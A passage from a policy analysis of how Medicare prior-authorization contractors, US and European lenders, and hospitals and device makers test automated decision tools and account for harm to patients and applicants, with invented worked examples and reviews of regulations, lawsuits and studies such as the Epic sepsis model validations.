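The most direct evidence about testing comes from Innovaccer, which warned CMS about a month before the launch that it had not fully tested its software and that some functions were missing. It blamed changing requirements, unclear procedures and a lack of time to test the whole process with doctors. CMS had announced the programme only six months before the start date and did not postpone the start. Innovaccer's temporary solution was to approve every request automatically, which it described as "the only path available". According to an April status report, it still had not finished developing or testing some features.

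This is a clear case of inadequate testing, but it doesn't fit the simple story about contractors and denials. A contractor that approves everything averts no spending and earns nothing, so Innovaccer was proposing to give up revenue. The pressure came from CMS's deadline. CMS did have less to lose than patients from a bad launch, which is the incentive argument again, one level up. (If Innovaccer did approve requests automatically, the approvals did not reach everyone. In March, one Ohio practice reported waiting more than six weeks for the number it needed to proceed.)

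EFF also asked for any tests of the contractors' systems for accuracy, bias or invented facts. EFF's list of the documents released so far includes the contracts, the companies' applications, weekly status reports and a guide to the quality scores, but no such tests. This doesn't show that nobody tested the systems, because CMS is still releasing records and the contractors may hold test results that they never gave to CMS.

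Like the lender, a contractor loses money when it approves a procedure it could have denied, and loses little when it wrongly denies one. If the payment rule affects testing, contractors should run more tests for missed waste than for wrong denials. Counting the test cases of each kind would be a fairly simple check. It would be better still to compare them with the tests run by reviewers who are paid the same whatever they decide, but no published study seems to have made this comparison for AI systems.

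### Congress and the next set of procedures

GAO's May 12 decision was about procedure. GAO concluded that the health department's announcement of WISeR was a rule, not a guidance document as the department had called it, because it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. GAO said the department should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not find that the contractors had wrongly denied care, and it said the programme's ultimate effect on coverage decisions was unclear.

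Eight days later, Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal the programme (Medicare Policy Initiative, *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, 2026). The Senate defeated the attempt in July (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Hanson reports a vote of 46 to 50, along party lines.

The opposition includes some Republicans. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the programme running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance before Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

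More patients could soon be affected, because CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting several weeks for a back injection is painful, but waiting that long for cancer treatment could shorten a patient's life.

### What insurers learn from appeals

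Private Medicare Advantage plans have made such decisions for much longer, and they publish more about appeals. These plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a role, so they don't measure how often AI is wrong.

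The reversal rate on appeal also doesn't measure how often denials in general are wrong. About 10% of all denials ended in a reversal, 2% in a failed appeal, and nobody appealed the other 88%. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true share should be well below the 82% reversed on appeal. Some reversals happen because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable.

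A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong than the reversal rate does. In 2022, the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is now old, and it doesn't separate denials made by software from those made by people.

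For algorithmic denials, the best-known figures come from a lawsuit filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The reversal rate again describes only the people who appealed. UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

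If those figures are even roughly right, the insurer had enough tests of its decisions, because each successful appeal showed it, for free, that a denial was wrong. But an insurer that kept its money on 998 of every 1,000 denials would have little financial reason to act on what it learned from the other two.

CMS could use the inspector general's method on WISeR. Independent doctors could review 300 randomly chosen denials from each contractor, which would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about four percentage points if the true share were near 13%. They could also check which of those patients eventually received the treatment and which gave up, and CMS could publish each contractor's results by name.

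## How do lenders account for harm to applicants?

US banks have had federal guidance on checking their models since 2011, but regulators wrote it to protect banks. Applicants depend on separate laws, which entitle them to reasons for a refusal and to corrections in their credit files. For some loans, these laws still forbid unequal effects that a lender cannot justify.

### What a bank counts as model risk

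On April 17, 2026, three banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. The 2011 definition did not include the word "financial" and covered adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. It could be read generously to include an applicant's loss, but its examples were all losses to the bank: lost money, poor business decisions and a damaged reputation. The new guidance does not mention reputation, although concern for its reputation was probably the most likely reason for a bank to notice an applicant's loss.

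In the invented example, a bank following the new definition would treat the losses like this:

| Loss | Amount | Would the bank record it? |
|---|---:|---|
| Money not recovered from wrong approvals | $120,000 | Yes |
| Profit missed through wrong refusals | $60,000 | Only if it estimates who would have repaid |
| Borrowers' fees and damaged credit | $60,000 | No |
| Refused applicants' losses | $300,000 | No, unless they lead to a legal bill |

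The guidance does recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but a lender has no repayment outcomes for the people it refused.

Banks also decide how closely to check a model by how much it matters to them. The Federal Reserve calls this materiality and bases it on the model's purpose and its "exposure", which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Suppose a model for a small personal loan programme leads a bank with $50 billion in assets to wrongly refuse 500 people, who lose $3,000 each. Their combined loss of $1.5 million equals 0.003% of the bank's assets. The bank might still rate the model as material because it helps manage credit risk, but the applicants' losses would not affect the rating.

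The guidance excludes some sources of error and covers others in less detail than before. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), leaving banks to rely on their general risk controls. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, so a tool like the one Wells Fargo used to refuse easier mortgage terms might not count as a model. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators dropped the old text's detailed discussion of verifying code and analysing cases where staff overrule a model. Code verification matters to applicants because the Equifax fault was a coding error.

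The regulators loosened the guidance partly in response to complaints, reported by Orrick, that examiners applied the old version more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. It still recommends that banks have independent experts who can force changes to a model, and that they validate models bought from outside. Some of that work will help applicants too. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

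### Reasons for a refusal

US applicants who are refused credit have a right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must state the specific, principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any score it used, and explain the applicant's rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors.

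Finding the reasons for a refusal is simple with a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the refused applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the biggest shortfalls. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there are no separate points to compare. A common solution is Shapley values, a method from game theory. The lender starts with a reference applicant, changes the factors one at a time to match the refused applicant, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

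Suppose a model uses only card balances and length of credit history:

| Card balances | Credit history | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---:|
| Low | Long | 10% |
| High | Long | 14% |
| Low | Short | 12% |
| High | Short | 24% |

The refused applicant has high balances and a short history, and the reference applicant has low balances and a long history. Changing the balances before the history adds 4 percentage points, and changing them after it adds 12, for an average of 8. The same calculation gives 6 for her history. The two averages add up to the whole difference between 10% and 24%, and the notice would list her balances first.

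That ranking depends on the reference applicant. If the lender chose one with high balances and a long history, her balances would contribute nothing, and the notice would list only her short history. But a longer history alone would leave her risk at 14%, above the invented lender's cutoff of about 13%, while paying down her cards would lower it to 12% and get her approved. The notice would describe the comparison correctly but lead her to work on her credit history instead of her balances.

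In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse vague reasons for refusing credit, and that they cannot pick the closest reason from a sample form if it isn't the real one. The circulars interpret Regulation B, which itself requires specific reasons, so lenders would still owe them to applicants if the bureau withdrew the circulars. The CFPB amended other parts of the regulation in April 2026 but left the section on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

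Banking regulators offer less guidance on AI credit refusals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, along with an appendix on compliance. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced plans to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

A refusal notice gives the reason for a decision but does not test whether the decision was right. If the model wrongly treats a short credit history as a sign that an applicant will default, a notice citing "short credit history" accurately states the reason for a bad refusal. Regulation B does not require the lender to reconsider.

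### Correcting a credit file

A notice is most useful when the mistake is in the applicant's credit file, because she may recognise it. If the notice mentions late payments and she has never made one, she can get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry:

1. She tells the credit reporting agency what is wrong and sends any evidence she has.
2. The agency passes the dispute to the company that supplied the information, within five business days.
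3. The agency investigates free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time.
4. It corrects or deletes anything inaccurate, and anything it cannot verify.
5. If she asks, it notifies lenders that received the report in the past six months.

If the agency keeps the entry, she can add a short statement to her file, but it is unlikely to affect an automated score.

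In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports to see how often disputes find errors. About one in five got a correction from at least one of the three big agencies, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough that fixing it could have got them better loan terms. These figures are old, but they show why the right to dispute errors matters, since a few corrections made a large difference to the price of a loan even though most made little.

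If the notice arrives 30 days after the application and the investigation takes another 30, the applicant gets her correction two months after applying. The lender has no duty to reopen her application or compensate her for the delay.

Applicants also have to see an error before they can dispute it. During the Equifax fault, people's credit files were correct but their scores were wrong, so reading the file would not have revealed the error. If the file and the score calculation are both correct but the model underestimates an applicant's creditworthiness, she has nothing to dispute.

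### Searching for a fairer model

For almost 50 years, Regulation B also included an "effects test". A lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral practice disadvantaged a protected group, such as Black or older applicants, much more than others. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. This gave lenders a reason to look for such alternatives when choosing models.

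To carry out such a search, a lender trains many versions of its model, leaving out some inputs or limiting their influence, and compares them on accuracy and approval rates. Outside mortgages, it generally may not ask applicants their race, so it estimates race from surnames and addresses and gets some people wrong. The results might look like this invented example, with accuracy measured by AUC:

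| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 0.80 | 64% | 48% | 0.75 |
| Without one input | 0.80 | 63% | 54% | 0.86 |
| Without several inputs | 0.77 | 61% | 57% | 0.93 |

Removing one input does not measurably reduce accuracy, so the lender would have trouble defending its current model. It is much harder to say whether the lender should accept the last model's lower accuracy. Equally accurate alternatives often exist because inputs such as income, savings and rent carry some of the same information. Models can combine these inputs differently and rank applicants about equally well overall, but still disagree about individuals. A lender that switches models will therefore reject some people whom the current model would approve.

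The search addresses only some of the harm from wrong refusals. The ratio does not show whether a higher approval rate comes from approving people who will repay or people who will default. When scores are noisier for some groups because their credit files are thin, changing the model may do little to make refusals more accurate. If the invented lender's 100 wrong refusals were spread evenly across all groups, the effects test would not have covered them.

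### The end of the effects test

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by using a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) justifies the change mainly by the wording of the statute. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying heavily on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which describes a result rather than a motive. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the bureau finds no similar language about results in it. The original effects test rested on congressional committee reports, which the bureau considers too weak to override the text.

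Opponents of the bureau's reading answer that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in a 1971 employment case, shortly before Congress passed ECOA, and that the 2015 decision covered a section on home loans with no wording about results. The bureau replies that nearby wording supported the claim in that case, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. However, a 1976 Senate report expressly stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of lenders' practices. Appeals courts have mostly assumed that ECOA allows these claims or accepted them with little analysis. The bureau's argument from the text is serious, but it departs from how federal agencies had read the law for decades.

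The CFPB also argues that the effects test discouraged new products and pushed lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which may be unconstitutional. Some lenders asked it to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the regulation. A lender may now worry that choosing a model because of its racial effects would look like intentional discrimination.

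In its cost analysis, the CFPB says lenders may save the time and resources they spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. It also accepts that some people may face more refusals or higher prices. The bureau expects other laws to limit both effects and says it lacks the data to estimate either. It did estimate each lender's one-time cost of adjusting to the change, at no more than $5,600 to $9,600.

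One industry group told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people. That is true where lending is profitable. The invented lender loses money on average when it approves applicants with a 20% chance of default, so it has no financial reason to look for the four in five who would repay. The threat of a lawsuit might have given it a reason, at least where the refusals fell mostly on one group.

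Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn the change. Two fair housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27. The companies are BLDS, which does statistical work for lenders and others, and SolasAI, a software developer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) describes both as fair lending consultancies, so they presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. The plaintiffs argue that the change violates the law, that the bureau skipped required procedures, and that its acting director did not validly hold office.

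The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the change during the case, so it remains in effect. The two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in that state on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

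A lender's remaining duties depend on the loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act still covers loans secured by homes, including refinancing and home equity loans. The federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation in January 2026, but repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. The biggest changes are therefore likely in credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as a Consumer Finance Monitor post welcoming the new rule points out.

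State law fills part of that gap. New Jersey's regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's fair lending law may cover unequal effects, according to NCLC. In 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, under state law, that it had failed to test its AI lending models for unfair effects. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A national lender may keep testing everywhere because of such states, but a lender that makes only car loans in a state with weaker law has less reason to.

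Outsiders will also have less information about why lenders refuse small businesses. In May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data it requires lenders to report on small-business loans, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*.

### Credit scoring in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their training data for bias. Lenders will have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27. These rules include the applicant's interests in the risk assessment, while the US guidance includes only the bank's. The duties do not start until December 2, 2027.

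For now, applicants rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An agency can therefore owe duties directly to an applicant, even though the applicant is not its customer.

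In 2025, the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Under that approach, the applicant with high card balances would learn that lower balances would have got her the loan, which is more useful than a ranked list of reasons.

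Under a revised EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for human involvement, give their side and request a review of the decision. A review can correct a wrong refusal if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the score.

Since 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to monitor the results those customers get. A refused applicant can also complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the lender to pay compensation. However, the duty does not oblige firms to lend, and the ombudsman generally lets lenders decide what risks to take. Applicants also have to suspect a mistake before they can complain about it.

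### What is missing from the map

Lenders' current practices cover different parts of a consequence map:

| Practice | Wrong output | Action | People affected | Size of their losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank model guidance | Errors that matter to the bank | Business decisions | Not required | Bank's losses only |
| Refusal notice | Gives reasons, does not look for errors | Refusal | Applicant | No |
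| Credit file dispute | Errors in the file | Corrections sent to past recipients on request | Person who disputes | No |
| Search for a fairer model | Unequal approval rates | Approvals and refusals | Protected groups | No |
| EU impact assessment, from December 2027 | Risks of harm | How the lender will use the system | Groups likely to be affected | Described, not priced |
| UK Consumer Duty | Foreseeable harm | Firm's treatment of customers | Retail customers | Monitored, with no set measure |

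None of the six US practices in the table requires a lender to work out how much a wrong refusal harms the applicant. None specifically requires the lender to consider the applicant's household either, although being refused a mortgage affects everyone who would have lived in the house.

Lenders could estimate some of these costs from data they can already buy. Credit records that show how refused applicants handled their other loans often contain enough information to estimate the interest rates they paid. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a three-year, $10,000 loan at 12%, and she borrows the same amount elsewhere at 24%. She pays about $60 a month more, or almost $2,200 over the life of the loan. A lender that checked a few hundred such cases each year could compare the typical extra cost to applicants with its own losses from defaults. Applicants who found no other loan would not appear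 in those records, so the lender would have to contact some of them and ask what they did without the money.

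## How do hospitals and medical device makers account for harm to patients?

The main safety standard for medical devices defines risk by harm to people, and England applies a similar approach to hospital software in general. US bank regulators, by contrast, define model risk by the harm an error does to the bank. US hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to test a predictive tool on their own patients, and many of the poorest hospitals do not.

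### From a wrong dose to an injured patient

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work, according to ANSI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard does not cover corporate and financial risks, according to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*.

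MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a software error, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Manufacturers often calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that the hazardous situation arises (P1) by the chance that it then leads to harm (P2). They consider this probability alongside the severity of the harm.

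The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out that wrong information cannot injure anyone directly, so software that only produces information causes harm through a longer chain of events.

Suppose a woman with arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. Her doctor says so during an appointment, but an AI note-taker writes "15 mg daily", a mistake that can be fatal if she follows it. The doctor signs the note without noticing. Three people might now act on it:

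- The patient reads the summary of her visit and starts taking the drug every day.
- A hospital doctor admits her a month later with a broken wrist and copies the dose onto the ward's drug chart.
- A pharmacist receives a repeat prescription drafted from the note, and either queries it or dispenses it.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the tool writes 100,000 notes that include a dose, and 500 of the doses are wrong. Doctors correct 400 before signing. Nobody uses the dose in 30 of the remaining 100 notes, and the other 70 divide like this:

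| Who acts on the note | Wrong notes | Patients who take a wrong dose | Seriously harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pharmacist | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Next clinician | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Patient | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 4 |

If the hazardous situation is a patient taking a wrong dose, its probability (P1) is 15 in 100,000 notes, and the probability that it leads to serious harm (P2) is 4 in 15. The overall probability of serious harm is therefore 4 in 100,000 notes. A test of the note-taker alone would show that it gets 99.5% of doses right, but would not measure what happens in the later steps.

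Patients suffer half of the serious harm even though they receive the fewest wrong notes, because nobody checks the dose after them. Pharmacists receive the most but catch nine in ten. Comparing the visit summary with the patient's existing prescription would therefore prevent more harm than a second check at the pharmacy. Catching errors also takes pharmacists' time, since they have to query 36 prescriptions, and neither the maker nor the hospital pays for that time.

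Manufacturers often lack good figures for these steps, especially for what happens after the output leaves their software. According to Naveen Agarwal's *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts*, engineers usually work forward from device failures and medical experts work backward from injuries, often separately. As a result, the links between hazards and harms are often wrong or missing. In the methotrexate example, the engineers' analysis might stop at "wrong dose in note" and the doctors' might begin at "overdose", so neither would include the pharmacist.

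ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the patients who bear the harm have no say in those criteria. The standard applies only to medical devices, and US law excludes much administrative software from that category. Companies often sell AI note-takers as administrative tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of US hospitals used AI note-taking in 2025, more than any other use of AI in the survey.

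### England's hazard logs and safety cases

England has two standards for health IT systems, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that use the systems. Under both, the organisation must keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, possible effects on patients, risk rating and controls. It must write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees this work and approves the documents.

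Two logs are useful because the manufacturer and the hospital know different things. The manufacturer of note-taking software might list "doctor reviews the note" as the control against wrong doses. The hospital can find out whether doctors with ten-minute appointments read their notes, and whether the software copies doses into prescriptions automatically. If the hospital finds that half of its doctors sign without reading, the manufacturer's safety case is no longer valid at that hospital.

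Suppliers seeking NHS England's approval through its assurance process must submit the plan, safety case and hazard log for review, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. Health and care bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" the standards, whose latest versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is less strict than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests when it tells developers that compliance is "legally required".

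That will probably change. A law in force since July 2025 lets the government set information standards that these bodies must follow. Another law, in force since February 2026, can extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

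In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found important gaps, including in AI governance. They also wanted better monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. The QRISK2 fault supports the case for better monitoring, since it lasted until 2016, seven years after the standards first appeared.

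### Which US hospitals test their tools

The best evidence on how US hospitals test predictive models comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* analyzed the 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias, according to the University of Minnesota.

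The figures improved the following year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and for bias from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored all or most models after launch. But the 2024 survey also shows large differences between hospitals:

| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
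|---|---:|---:|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Using the leading vendor's patient records | 80% | 64% |
| Using another vendor's | 52% | 45% |

Money and staff probably explain much of why some hospitals test their AI models more than others. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own tools tested more. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that hospitals in the most deprived areas tested less. Their patients are more exposed to undetected errors, and a rural patient may have no other hospital nearby.

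Independent hospitals are also less likely to use these tools, which limits the harm. In 2024, 37% of them used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in a health system. About 22 of every 100 independent hospitals used models without reporting that they had tested most of them for accuracy, compared with about 21 of every 100 hospitals in a system. Patients at the two kinds of hospital were about equally likely to encounter this gap in reported testing, because independent hospitals used less AI. If independent hospitals adopt more tools without more testing, their patients will become more likely to encounter it.

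The survey relies on one person at each hospital to know what everyone else has tested. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. Far fewer said their hospital had tested nothing. If the person most familiar with IT doesn't know whether anyone tested the models, the hospital is unlikely to be acting on the results. The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were or whether anyone traced the errors to patients.

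There are no comparable figures yet for generative AI, which is spreading faster. Richwine and colleagues report that 61% of hospitals used generative AI built into their patient record systems in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Their study covers how hospitals use these tools but doesn't examine whether hospitals test them.

### Who bore the errors of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest US vendor of patient record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to the NHLBI, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

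Those figures imply that it correctly flagged 843 cases and raised a false alarm in roughly 6,100 others, or about seven false alarms for every correct flag. The researchers also found that only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly. These were the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, and there were about 33 false alarms for each of them.

Nurses and doctors bore much of the burden of the false alarms because they had to check each patient. So did patients who had unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics, and others on the ward who waited while staff responded. The missed cases put patients with sepsis at risk, but it is harder to say how many were worse off. A missing alert made no difference if a doctor recognised the sepsis anyway, or would have missed it without the software too. It did harm if staff took it as reassurance, or if the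 hospital had relied on the model instead of a better way of screening.

Epic's own results had looked better, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Later studies support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside tests covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

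Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the original at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When both versions were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version therefore still raised about three to seven false alarms for each correct one.

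The 60% also leaves out some patients. The new model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there in time. Wong and colleagues also identified sepsis partly by looking for cultures and antibiotics that doctors had ordered. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis and she never received treatment, she would not count as a missed case.

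A hospital can't safely copy another's alert settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, staff would have had fewer false alarms, but the system would have flagged fewer patients with sepsis. As with a lender's cutoff, the threshold will be too high if the hospital considers only staff time.

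All four health systems adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the results may not apply to a hospital without the staff to do that. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### When cost stands in for need

The sepsis model often predicted its target incorrectly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a tool that predicted the cost of patients' care well, but cost was the wrong target. Hospitals and insurers used its cost rankings to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs.

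Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients who were equally ill, partly because they had less access to care. The tool therefore ranked them as healthier. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Selecting patients by illness instead of cost would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

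Missed cases harmed sick patients, disproportionately Black, who did not get the extra nurses and appointments. Unlike a false sepsis alert, a false alarm here gave a healthier patient help she needed less, which probably did her no harm. The hospital paid for her place, and the patient who would otherwise have had it went without the extra care.

An ordinary bias test could have missed this problem because the tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Finding it required comparing the tool's scores with how ill patients were. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The manufacturer already had the data for this change, but nobody made the change until outsiders examined the records.

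In 2024, a federal rule required health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the tools they use in patient care. The rule may have contributed to the rise in bias testing. The survey covered only whether hospitals tested for bias, not whether they questioned what a model was predicting.

### What device reports leave out

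Manufacturers of medical devices on the US market must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

*More than algorithms* (2023), by Lyell, Wang and colleagues, examined 266 reports, filed from 2015 to October 2021, on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient and 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the reported events. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were four times as likely to involve harm.

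Staff can see that an image is poor or that a machine has stopped working, but a wrong AI output often looks like a right one. If a tool misses a small tumour, the scan goes into the file as normal, and the cancer may come to light two years later at another hospital. To report the error, a doctor there would have to get the old scan, find the tumour on it, learn that AI had helped to read it, and decide that the tool contributed to the delay.

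Even a complete report records little about what the patient lost. It can record that she died or needed surgery, but not how she would have fared with a correct reading, which the counterfactual test of harm requires. It doesn't cover lost wages or the effect on her family. A needless biopsy that leaves no lasting damage would probably not count as a serious injury. As with the incident databases, a count of reports can't show which product is safer, because the reports leave out how many patients each product was used on. If a note-taker isn't legally a device, none of these duties apply to its errors.

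### Loosening review in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

| Patients | What the physician does | When the physician can catch an error |
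|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | After treatment may have started |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Only if the case is in the sample |

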